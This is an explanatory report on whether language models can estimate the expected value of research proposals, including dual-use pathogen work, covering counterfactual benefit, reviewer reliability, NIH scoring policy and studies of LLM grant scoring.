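# Whether language models can estimate the scientific and public-health value of research proposals

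## What the value of a research proposal is, and why screening needs an estimate of it

A value estimate for a research proposal states how much good the project is expected to do and how uncertain that expectation is. Funders make such judgements when they choose between applications, and people who screen research for danger need them too. A screener assessing a proposal to study a dangerous pathogen has to judge both what could go wrong and what the work is worth, because a risk that is unacceptable for a trivial result may be acceptable for a vaccine. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) now requires researchers in the United States to weigh risks against benefits before they seek federal money for potentially dangerous work of this kind. According to the WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), no international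 standard exists for doing so. Some funders are exploring whether language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, can help to score applications. Whether such a model could also give screeners the benefit estimate they lack depends first on what that estimate should measure.

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results or materials someone could also use to cause serious harm. A much-discussed case dates from 2011, when researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between mammals through respiratory droplets. Its defenders argued that the work would help the world respond to an emerging H5N1 pandemic. Critics feared first a deliberate release and later an accidental one, as Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, recounts. ("Gain of function" here means giving a pathogen a new or stronger ability, such as spreading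 more easily.)

Misuse risk is the probability that someone uses the research to cause harm, multiplied by the size of the harm. A one-in-100,000 chance of misuse that destroys two million years of healthy life is a misuse risk of 20 years. Misuse risk excludes laboratory accidents, which the ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* also lists separately from crime and terrorism, and from "information risk", where a published study helps someone do harm.

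A language model produces a score much as it produces any other text. It assigns probabilities to the words that might come next, and the software draws one of them. If the model is given a proposal, a set of marking criteria and a request for a mark from 1 to 6, the next word will usually be a number, though not the same number on every run. For this reason Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, gave models a long and a short version of the funders' own assessment criteria, paired each version with five slightly different wordings of the request, and averaged the ten scores. Four answers of 4 and one of 5, for example, average 4.2, which they read as a hint that the proposal is slightly better than a 4. The average is steadier than any one answer, but it is still a mark on the funder's scale and doesn't separate the project's chances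 of success from its importance.

### Expected value and counterfactual benefit

A screener's estimate needs those parts separately. The expected value of a project is a product of three factors:

expected value = chance that the work succeeds × value of success × share of that value that would not have come anyway

Thelwall and colleagues describe the scoring of proposals as, in part, an estimate of the likelihood of success and of the value of that success, which are the first two terms of the formula. The third term restricts value to counterfactual benefit, meaning benefit that would not have come, or would have come later, without the project. If a rival group would reach the same result two years later, the project deserves credit only for two years of earlier use. The formula treats success as all or nothing, which it rarely is, and leaves out the fact that a failed experiment can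 spare others the same mistake. A fuller version would list several possible outcomes, multiply the probability of each by its value, and add the results.

An invented example shows how much the third factor can matter. A distinguished laboratory proposes to determine the structure of a protein on the surface of a virus so that vaccine designers can target it. The question is important and the method is sound. The project has an 80% chance of success, and success would save 1,000 years of healthy life through a better vaccine. But two other laboratories are within months of finding the same structure, so only 5% of the benefit depends on this project. Its expected value is 0.8 × 1,000 × 0.05, or 40 years. A second, duller proposal would test whether an existing vaccine survives a week without refrigeration. It has a 50% chance of success, and success would save 200 years of healthy life.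 Nobody else plans to run the test, so 90% of the benefit depends on this project. Its expected value is 0.5 × 200 × 0.9, or 90 years, more than twice that of the first proposal. Without the third factor, the estimates would be 800 and 100 years, and the first proposal would rank higher.

In the dispute over research on dangerous pathogens, the counterfactual is whether a safer experiment could have done the same job. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, start from the Nuremberg Code, the founding statement of clinical research ethics. They read it as permitting experiments that endanger human life only if the humanitarian benefits sufficiently offset the risks and could not be achieved by safer means. US guidance from 2017 set a narrower test, which was whether a safer and equally effective method could address "the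 same question". Evans objects that changing the method nearly always changes the question, so hardly any experiment would fail this test. He would compare experiments by the ends they serve, and he cites a benefit analysis by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which found that risky gain-of-function work was uniquely useful for only 9 of 24 scientific and public-health goals in influenza research and 3 of 13 in research on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

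These counts do not show how much value the risky work has, because they treat every goal as equal. The nine influenza goals might account for most of the benefit or very little of it. Defenders of the work also reply that safer methods can only suggest that a virus might become able to spread among people, whereas altering the virus proves it. Evans himself allows that such work may contribute something unique to developing an animal model for MERS. A safer alternative reduces the risky project's counterfactual benefit only if someone is going to carry it out. If nobody is, the alternative still offers a better use of the same money, so it should be compared with the risky project as a rival proposal with its own expected value.

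### Scientific value and public-health value

The "value of success" in the formula can mean scientific value, which is what a project adds to knowledge, or public-health value, which is the illness and death it prevents compared with what would have happened without it. The vaccine-storage test above has little scientific value but a good deal of public-health value.

The H5N1 experiments show how research can also have high scientific value but little public-health value. They identified exact genetic changes that let particular laboratory strains spread between mammals, which was new knowledge. Critics doubted that wild flu viruses were likely to acquire these changes. If the critics are right, health agencies gain little from monitoring wild viruses for the published sequences, and a less precise study of many viruses could help them more. Evans also points out that advocates of gain-of-function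 work typically defend it by its uses, such as vaccines, treatments and disease surveillance, rather than by the value of knowledge for its own sake. A high score for scientific merit therefore doesn't test their main claim.

That claim is much disputed. *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, a reply to virologists who had defended the field, concedes that gain-of-function research in the broad sense contributed to approved products, including COVID-19 vaccines built on a harmless carrier virus. But it argues that none of the experiments in the defenders' table that created or enhanced a potential pandemic pathogen led to a product approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The reply comes from one side of the dispute. Product approval measures the right kind of value, but it is a narrow test, since better surveillance can save lives without any new product.

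### Three stand-ins for value

Nobody can observe a proposal's expected value directly, so studies of language models compare the models' estimates with three main stand-ins: reviewer scores, citations or experimental results, and health outcomes.

Reviewer scores are available when funders decide, and they cover rejected proposals as well as funded ones. But they are opinions, and experts often disagree sharply. Thelwall and colleagues note that a score may depend on whether a proposal fits the reviewer's own school of thought, and that reviewers tend to be harsher on topics they know well. Scores are also limited by the questions funders ask. The "vision" and "approach" criteria that the researchers took from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council cover quality, importance, timeliness, feasibility and potential benefits, but not whether the same result would arrive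 without the grant.

Citations record how other researchers later used a piece of work. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the potential impact of a paper *p* as the sum of the new citations it can expect in each year *t* after publication, or I(p) = Σ E[c_t(p)]. To keep comparisons fair, it pairs papers from the same field and year. However, only published papers have citations, so this measure excludes proposals that failed or never got funding. A citation shows that a researcher found the work useful, but not that it improved patients' health. And a group that publishes a month before its rivals may collect the citations for a result that they would soon have produced anyway.

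An experiment's result is evidence of how likely the proposal was to succeed, but not of how valuable success would be. Checking a machine-written proposal against the papers that scientists later published has a similar limit. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) stresses that such a match is not equivalent to novelty, correctness or benefit to society, and that proposals without a match may still be valuable. Luck also affects results, so research can turn out badly even if the proposal was worth trying. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a reasonable vaccine idea that its developers had to abandon because of unexpected side effects.

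Health outcomes, meaning deaths and years of illness averted, are the closest measure of public-health value. They are also the slowest to appear and the hardest to credit to one project, because a laboratory finding reaches patients only after trials, manufacture and decisions by health services. Basic research may show no health benefit for decades. Even a complete record of what happened to patients would not show what would have happened without the research, so analysts have to estimate that separately.

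### Measuring how good an estimate is

Once a study has chosen a stand-in for a proposal's value, it needs a measure of how well the model's estimates match that stand-in. Suppose a model estimated the benefit of five projects in advance, and their actual benefit became known years later. All the figures are invented and count years of healthy life saved.

| Project | Model's estimate | Actual benefit | Model's rank | Actual rank |
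|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 100 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 110 | 60 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 100 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 80 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Rank correlation (Spearman's rho) compares the two orderings and ignores the amounts. It runs from -1, when one order is the exact reverse of the other, through 0, when they are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical. The two ranks of the five projects differ by 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 14. With *n* projects and no ties, rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 84/120, or 0.3.

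Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model picks the better project. Five projects make ten pairs. The model picks correctly in six of them and wrongly in four (it prefers B to A, D to A, D to C and E to C), so its accuracy is 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, here 0.2. Adding one to tau and halving the result gives the pairwise accuracy. Thelwall and colleagues made the same conversion for their best-performing model, whose tau against average reviewer scores was between 0.15 and 0.22. It would pick the proposal that reviewers preferred in 57% to 61% of pairs. The invented model is about as accurate as this real one, but the real one was tested only on whether it matched reviewers' opinions.

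Pairwise figures from different studies are not directly comparable, because some pairs are easier to judge than others. Tong and colleagues built their pairs so that one paper had significantly more citations than the other, and any judge will do better on such pairs than on pairs with similar citation counts.

Calibration concerns the amounts. The five estimates average 90 years and the five benefits average 40, so the model overstates by 50 years on average. Subtracting 50 from every estimate would correct the average but leave rho at 0.3, with project D still second from the top. A model could also put all five projects in perfect order while overstating each benefit tenfold. Calibration applies to probabilities too. For example, about 70% of the projects to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance succeed.

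Real models show a similar pattern when their scores are compared with reviewers' scores. In one of the four UK funding calls that Thelwall and colleagues studied, human reviewers gave an average of 4.09 out of 6, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.83. The Google model Gemma 3 27B averaged 4.86 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so its scores were higher and closer together. A funder with a fixed budget can still use such scores, since it only has to rank the applications and start from the top. A screener also needs to know how large the benefit is, because it has to weigh that benefit against the risk of misuse.

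### What a missing or inflated benefit does to a decision

Suppose the protein-structure project, with its expected value of 40 years, also carries the misuse risk of 20 years from the earlier example. On these figures the project should go ahead, because its expected value exceeds its risk. A screener who records only the risk counts the value as zero and refuses the project, and would refuse every other proposal with any misuse risk, however valuable. Real screeners who look only at risk usually tolerate a small amount of it. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because two proposals with equal risk still receive the same verdict when one could lead to a vaccine and the other to nothing.

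Refusals of this kind do harm that is hard to see, since nobody can point to a treatment that was never developed. Infectious-disease experts raised this concern about the new US restrictions, which they said could weaken preparedness for future outbreaks (*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, Infection Control Today, 2026). Ordinary grant screening has the same problem. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) argue that where an early rejection is irreversible, a screening system should above all avoid losing good proposals. Their argument applies only partly to research on dangerous pathogens, where an approval can also be irreversible because nobody can recall a published method or an escaped virus.

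An inflated benefit causes the opposite error. If the screener overlooks the two rival laboratories and credits the project with 800 years instead of 40, the project would pass even with a misuse risk of 500 years. Applicants know their own project best, and under the new US policy they help write the assessment of its benefits, but they also believe in the project and can overstate its benefits without being dishonest. *Biosecurity in Emerging Life Sciences Technologies, a Canadian Public Health Perspective* describes reviews that weighed the risks of misuse against "assumed potential benefits", and a 2013 exchange over gain-of-function flu research. The European Society for Virology wrote to the President of the European Commission to caution against prohibiting dual-use research, because of its potential benefits. Two months later he received a letter on behalf of the Foundation for Vaccine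 Research that challenged many of those benefits.

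## Choosing what to check an estimate against

A language model's estimate needs a more independent check than the claims of applicants or their opponents. The usual check is expert reviewers' scores, but these are a good check only if reviewers broadly agree with one another and the proposals they prefer turn out better.

### How far reviewers agree

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, replicated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. They compared 43 reviewers' ratings and written critiques of the same group of 25 applications and found no agreement about quality in either. An application's outcome appeared to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

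This was a hard test, however, because all of the proposals were ones NIH had funded, some straight away and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Reviewers who can't tell excellent proposals from good ones may still be able to recognize bad ones.

Review panels usually discuss applications, which can make agreement look better than it is. Carnes and Pier (2017) report results from an earlier study by the same group, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but -0.05 between panels. Members of the same panel had come to agree, but different panels agreed no more than chance would produce, so someone who sees only one panel's final score could easily think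 it more precise than it is.

A much larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), gives a less bleak picture. It collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analysed 89,284 of them, covering 24,690 applications. It measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from other sources, such as who did the reviewing. For a single review, this ranged from 0.18 at the Foundation Dam to 0.29 at the Norwegian Cancer Society.

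Averaging several reviews makes the score more reliable. If one review has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of *k* independent reviews a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Dam had an average of 4.58 reviews per application, which raises its reliability from 0.18 to 0.50. The Cancer Society's average scores reached 0.65. By the same formula, the Cancer Society would need 8 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, and Dam would need 14.

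Choosing reviewers more carefully may do less to make their scores reliable than adding more reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement in subject specialists' reviews than in other reviewers', though they had expected less. Specialists may notice more disputable points, or funders may send them the most complex applications. Correcting every score for the reviewer's usual severity reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, so harsh and lenient markers were not the main source of disagreement either.

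Ranking applications seems to give steadier results than rating them. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* (Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues, 2023) studied 3,156 applications to a Canadian programme whose reviewers rated applications and then put them in order. When reviewers judged the applicants, their agreement (intraclass correlation) was 0.54 for ratings and 0.59 for rankings. When they judged the research plans of the 1,096 applications that advanced, it fell to 0.25 for ratings and 0.38 for rankings. Possible reasons for the drop include that the weaker applicants had already been eliminated and that plans may be harder to judge than careers. Among the criteria for judging applicants, reviewers agreed more about productivity (0.50) than about vision (0.35). The lower agreement about plans and vision makes reviewers' scores harder to use as a check on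 a value estimate, which is about what a project will do.

Some studies report high agreement between reviewers. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of a large set of proposals to a European Union research scheme, found that independent assessments were close to each other and to the score after discussion. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. If nearly every proposal earns a high mark, reviewers will give similar marks even when they rank the proposals differently.

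The Norwegian data show how closeness and reliability can come apart. Dam's reviewers differed least, with scores an average of 0.54 points from the application's mean on a seven-point scale, yet Dam had the lowest reliability because its applications all received similar scores. At the Kavli Trust the average gap was 1.00 point, but scores there were more spread out and the reliability of a single review was higher, at 0.26. (Kavli had only twelve reviewers, so its figures may not generalise.)

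Agreement also depends on how strong the proposals are. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* compared pairs of reviewers using a hypothetical funding threshold. The pairs agreed about whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. A language model could therefore match reviewers quite well overall by spotting weak proposals, yet help little in choosing between strong ones.

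Noisy scores also limit how well any model can appear to perform. Suppose a model predicted exactly the average score that an unlimited number of similar reviewers would give each proposal. Its expected correlation with a real group's average score would be only the square root of that group's reliability. That is about 0.71 for a group with a reliability of 0.50, and about 0.42 for single reviews with a reliability of 0.18. If a model's correlation with the first group's average score is 0.35, dividing by 0.71 gives an estimated correlation of 0.49 with the average score of an unlimited group. This corrects for noise in the scores, but not for mistakes that all the reviewers share.

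### Whether reviewers' scores predict results

Scores could be noisy and still predict which projects do well. Li and Agha (*Science*, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, institution and career stage, so reviewers were not simply rewarding well-known applicants. According to slides about the study from the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA, 2015), the scores carry information about quality that is not available elsewhere.

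Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) re-analyzed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile score of 20 or better (lower is better). They argued that this is the range that matters, because NIH seldom funds applications with worse scores and some of its institutes have funded only about the top tenth.

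Within this range, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Fang and colleagues split the grants in half at 128 citations, and the median score was 9 in the upper half and 10 in the lower half. If someone picked one grant at random from each half, the grant with more citations would have the better score about 54% of the time, counting ties as half. Even among the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

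The two findings are compatible because averages can differ substantially even when individual results are nearly unpredictable. In the re-analysis, each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so a grant at the 5th percentile would earn 96 more citations, on average, than one at the 15th. But the typical error in predicting a single grant's citations from its score was about 600 (the square root of the mean squared error that Fang and colleagues report). The difference in averages is therefore useful to an agency that funds thousands of grants but of little use to someone screening a single proposal.

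Restricting the sample to high scores also weakens the correlation. The standard deviation of percentile scores is about 29 across all applications, but less than 6 among grants in the top 20 percentiles. Fang and colleagues' result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. If citations fell at the same rate across all applications, with the same scatter around the trend, the correlation would be about 0.4.

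That figure is too high, since a loss of 9.6 citations per point can't continue for 100 points when half the grants earned fewer than 128 citations. Still, the calculation shows that reviewers who are moderately good at judging all applications could look almost useless at judging the best ones. Li and Agha's sample had a wider range of scores, including many grants with percentiles worse than 40, which few institutes would fund today.

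Part of the correlation may not reflect reviewers' skill. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while NIH was becoming more selective, so newer grants could have both better scores and more citations. Fang and colleagues raise this possibility but note that the earlier analysis found that the year of funding did not affect the relationship between scores and results.

Back-tests of a language model on funded grants have the same restriction, so even a good model's estimates may correlate only weakly with citations. A fairer test would compare how strongly the model's estimates and the human scores for the same grants each correlate with citations.

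### The missing outcomes of rejected proposals

Researchers can't remove the restriction by collecting more data, because a project that never happened has no results. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 2,063 applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) from 1999 to 2006, but its citation analysis covers only the 227 that were funded. Some rejected projects go ahead later with other money, but these are probably more promising than the rest, or have better-connected applicants, so their results are weak evidence of how the others would have turned out.

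Selection can also distort comparisons among funded projects. When an agency funds an application with a poor score, its staff may have seen promise that the reviewers missed. Such projects would tend to do better than others with the same score, which would make reviewers look less accurate than they are. Fang and colleagues describe a bias in the opposite direction. NIH often cuts the budgets of grants it funds as exceptions, and a smaller budget could reduce their output. These exceptions made up 13% of its main research grants in fiscal years 2003 to 2007.

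A lottery would solve part of the problem. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and let NIH choose among them at random or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council had already adopted a lottery for one of its grant programmes. The main argument for lotteries is that they save reviewers' time, but they would also help anyone testing a model. Chance rather than score would decide which proposals in the draw were funded, so the funded projects would fairly represent the rest of the draw. Proposals that reviewers kept out of the draw would still have no outcomes.

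### NIH's plan to stop reporting final scores

Doubts about what scores can distinguish have begun to affect policy. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (14 August 2026) proposes replacing reported scores with three categories. At present, at least three reviewers give each application a preliminary score from 1 to 9, and the panel generally discusses the better-scoring half. All panel members then score each discussed application, and the average becomes its final score. Panels would still score applications this way under the proposal, but applicants, NIH staff and advisory councils would learn only whether an application was "most competitive" (the top 25%), "competitive" (the next 25%) or "not discussed". They would still receive the written critiques and the assigned reviewers' scores on individual criteria.

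NIH argues that final scores are estimates that distinguish between applications only to a limited extent, and that they receive too much emphasis. It wants its staff to weigh the whole review alongside health priorities, the research workforce and the balance of projects it already funds.

The Society for Neuroscience (2026) accepts that scores may not separate two closely ranked applications, but says they can still show an important difference between the top and bottom of a panel's list. It warns that peer review would become more like an eligibility screen, with administrators choosing among the applications that pass, and that Congress and the public would find it harder to see when those choices departed from the reviewers' judgement. AIBS (2026) also opposes the plan, and Mondaq (2026), a legal news site, lists a growing perception of political influence among the possible drawbacks.

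Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, adds two practical objections. The "competitive" category would include both applications that narrowly missed funding and applications that need a complete redesign. Staff who could no longer see a ranking might also build their own undocumented rankings from the written critiques.

The evidence on prediction supports NIH's premise that scores are falsely precise better than it supports the proposed "most competitive" category. Fang and colleagues found little difference in citations between grants with neighbouring scores, but grants at the 2nd percentile or better earned significantly more citations than the rest. The category would hide that difference and create a new distinction between the 25th and 26th percentiles. NIH could instead report each score with a margin of error, which would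 address the false precision without withholding information.

The comment period closed on 13 October 2026. NIH had promised to publish an analysis of the responses, but by early December it had apparently released neither the analysis nor a decision.

If NIH adopts the plan, outside researchers will find it harder to compare a model's scores with those of NIH panels. The final scores would still exist, but researchers would depend on NIH to share them, as one of its officials did for the re-analysis by Fang and colleagues. Marcum instead wants NIH to publish full scores for all applications, including unfunded ones. He also supports a marketplace where other funders could find highly rated applications that NIH had turned down. Researchers could then study the outcomes of some proposals that NIH rejected.

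### The yardsticks compared

What to measure is an open question. In June 2026, NIH's *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026) invited the public to suggest which features of modern science the agency should measure and reward. The COSSA slides list several possible meanings of the "best" project, from the one with the most citations to the one whose treatments save the most quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by the patient's health). They also raise the question of whether the best scores should go to the best projects overall or to the best of those that would otherwise go unfunded. The second option would reward counterfactual benefit (what the funding adds), which none of the yardsticks below measures directly. The yardsticks have different weaknesses, so doing fairly well on several is stronger evidence that a model can estimate value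 than doing very well on reviewer scores alone.

| Yardstick | What it measures | When it is available | How noisy it is | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer's score | One expert's opinion of merit | At the funding decision | Very noisy: reliability of 0.18 to 0.29 in Norway | Ideas that nobody submitted |
| Average of several reviewers' scores | Shared expert opinion of merit | At the funding decision | Moderately noisy: reliability of 0.50 to 0.65 in Norway | Ideas that nobody submitted; at NIH, final scores for applications that the panel did not discuss |
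| Result of the proposed experiment | Whether the work succeeded | Usually months or years after funding | Depends on the experiment and on luck | Rejected proposals, which have no observed result, and failures that nobody published |
| Publications and citations | Use by other researchers | Usually several years after funding | Very noisy for a single project; also varies by field and year | Rejected proposals, which have no observed outcome, and unpublished work |
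| Patents, drug candidates and clinical trials | Progress towards practical use | Often many years after funding | Very noisy, because most projects produce none | Rejected proposals, and useful work that leads to no product |
| Health outcomes | Illness and death prevented | Often decades after funding | Very noisy, because many other causes affect health | Rejected proposals, and findings that never reached patients |

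## Having a model score grant proposals

Reviewers' scores are the easiest benchmark for testing a language model, though they are noisy. Funders also have a practical reason to run this test. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the UK's public research councils, now funds half as many grants as it did seven years earlier, while applications have risen by more than 80%, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI to smooth peer review*. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, notes that some of the pressure may come from AI tools that make applications easier to write, and some from tighter finances.

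### How the UK test worked

Thelwall and colleagues obtained 2,267 applications from UKRI, submitted to four calls in 2023 that were open to any topic. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) ran two of the calls, and the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) ran the other two. Each application came with marks from outside reviewers, in whole numbers from 1 to 6. Shortlisted applications also had marks from 0 to 10 that funding panel members gave before meeting. UKRI could not supply the panels' final scores from its systems.

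The team worked in a secure, UKRI-controlled computing environment with no internet access. They converted each application to plain text and sent it to a model with two sets of instructions. In the standing instructions, they told the model to act as an expert academic reviewer and listed the funder's published criteria, either as headings alone or with detailed questions under each. The request contained the application, a reminder that it dated from 2023, and the funder's six-point scale, from 1 (flawed) to 6 (outstanding). In it, they asked for a written assessment and then a score, with fractions allowed.

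Each application received ten scores, one for each combination of five prompt wordings and two versions of the criteria. The team ranked the applications in each call by average score and calculated the rank correlation with the experts' scores. They ignored the absolute values because the models' scores were too high and bunched together.

All six models were open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computer. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, each had 32 billion parameters and were "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These two ran so slowly that the team used only the longer version of the criteria with them, which gave five scores per application instead of ten.

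All six models had less information than the reviewers did. UKRI provided only the "vision" and "approach" sections of each application, although the criteria also covered the team, the budget and research ethics. Thelwall and colleagues kept these criteria in the instructions because the approach section might contain some relevant information. They regard their correlations as conservative because the models didn't see the full applications.

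### How closely the model matched the experts

Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the Gemma models, did best. Its rho with reviewers' average scores was 0.26, or 0.24 when the team averaged only five scores. In 57% to 61% of pairs of applications, it favored the same application as the reviewers did. The team had chosen it as their main model before the test, so its lead is unlikely to come from selecting whichever model happened to score highest. The smallest Gemma did much worse, but the margins of error were too wide to separate most of the others.

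Average scores are easier to match than single ones, so it is fairer to compare how well the model and a human each match a single reviewer. The model's mean correlation with single reviewers was 0.19, and the reviewers' mean correlation with one another was 0.24.

| Funding call | Applications | Two reviewers | Model and one reviewer | Two panellists | Model and one panellist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
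| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| ESRC 2 | 752 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Mean | | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The gap is much wider for panellists, who agreed with one another at 0.38 but with the model at only 0.14. Part of this gap is an artefact, because panellists saw the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own marks and so shared information that the model lacked. Each panellist also marked several applications in the same call, which may have made their use of the scale more consistent.

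The shortlist had already excluded the weakest applications, which lowers correlations. In the first ESRC call, where panellists' marks were closest together, the model's correlation with two of the three sets of marks was almost zero (0.003 and 0.020). But panellists marking the same shortlist still agreed with one another better than the model agreed with them, so a funder should not rely on a model like this to choose among shortlisted applications.

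### Correcting for disagreement among reviewers

Thelwall and colleagues don't correct their correlations for noise in the reviewers' scores, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that each reviewer's score is the consensus (the average of an unlimited number of similar reviewers) plus an error of the reviewer's own. Two reviewers then resemble each other only because each resembles the consensus:

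correlation between two reviewers = (correlation of one reviewer with the consensus)²

The correlation between two reviewers is 0.24, so a single reviewer's correlation with the consensus is the square root of 0.24, or about 0.49. The model resembles a single reviewer for the same reason:

correlation of model with one reviewer = (correlation of model with the consensus) × (correlation of one reviewer with the consensus)

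Dividing 0.19 by 0.49 gives the model a correlation of about 0.39 with the consensus (0.38 before rounding). The averages point to the same figure. If three reviewers scored each application, the Spearman–Brown formula gives their average a reliability of 0.49 and a correlation with the consensus of 0.70. Dividing the model's 0.26 by 0.70 gives 0.38. (Applications usually had between two and six scores, so three is a guess.)

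Before the correction, the model did slightly better on EPSRC applications than on ESRC ones. Correcting each call separately gives values from 0.36 to 0.40, with no consistent advantage for either council. This fits Thelwall and colleagues' suggestion that the model may have looked better on EPSRC applications partly because EPSRC's experts agreed more with one another.

The calculation assumes that reviewers are interchangeable and that their errors are independent of one another and of the model's. It also treats rank correlations as ordinary ones, which makes little difference here. Independence is the doubtful assumption. If two reviewers come from the same school of thought, they agree partly because they share its tastes, and 0.49 overstates how close either is to the consensus of the whole field. Independence clearly fails for the panellists, who had all read the same reviews, so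 the formula doesn't apply to them.

If two roughly normal sets of scores have a correlation of *r*, they rank a fraction ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π of pairs in the same order. By this formula, the model would order 63% of pairs as the consensus does, and a single reviewer would order 66% that way. The small difference makes the low raw correlations look less discouraging.

Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a model might replace one reviewer. Under the same assumptions, the average score of three reviewers has a correlation of 0.70 with the consensus, and the average score of two has a correlation of 0.62. Adding the model's score to the two reviewers' scores, with the best possible weighting, raises the correlation to about 0.67. The model would therefore recover more than half of the correlation lost by dropping the third reviewer. Replacing that reviewer would be a useful saving for a funder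 that trusts the consensus.

Agreement with the consensus can be a misleading test of a value estimate, however, because a model that reproduces reviewers' shared mistakes gets credit for them. Thelwall and colleagues also suggest that experts might be more open to a proposal on an emerging challenge, such as a new virus, which a model that matches patterns in older text might undervalue. This difference would matter a good deal in screening research on pathogens, but their study did not test for it.

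### Swedish fellowships and the effect of more text

A smaller test on medical research gave similar results. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, used 142 applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1994, which are public under Swedish law. In a well-known 1997 study, Wennerås and Wold used the same files to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores. Because those scores are the benchmark, a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce the bias.

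The researchers scanned the printed applications, corrected the text by hand and removed personal information. They translated the Swedish applications into English with Gemma 3 27B and checked the translations. Each model gave marks from 0 to 4 for the research question, the method and the applicant's competence, and repeated this five times. Separate marks are more useful to a screener than one overall score, because the method affects the chance of success and the research question affects the value of success. The correlations with the experts' marks were weak but usually positive for all three criteria.

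Thelwall and colleagues report that Gemma 3 27B again did best, with a rho of 0.33 when it had only the title and summary and 0.24 when it had the full text. None of the four other models that processed both versions did better with the full text. Qwen 3 stayed at 0.25, while the smaller DeepSeek R1 fell from 0.21 to 0.12.

The decline may be due to chance. With 142 proposals, a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value from about 0.18 to 0.47, and Sandström and Thelwall conclude that neither version was clearly better. It is still surprising that several thousand extra words on background and methods did not help.

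One possible reason is that the summary already contains most of what the models can use. Earlier research on journal articles suggests that models may recognize the topics and methods that reviewers in a field tend to value, and an application's title and summary usually show both. The full text adds detail that different models handle differently, and the models agreed with one another less when they had it. The full texts also lacked their figures, which may have made some passages harder to follow.

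Sandström and Thelwall therefore call the scores "pattern-based guesses" rather than evaluations. A guess based on topic can still be informative, because some topics are more promising than others. But it is poor evidence about whether a particular experiment will work, which often depends on details such as the controls or the sample size. A screener who wants to estimate the chance of success can't assume that a model has checked such details just because they were in the text it was given.

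The Swedish data also show why agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. The models' overall scores had an average correlation of 0.34 with one another but only 0.22 with the experts' scores. Models can share the same tendencies, so five of them can all score a proposal too highly.

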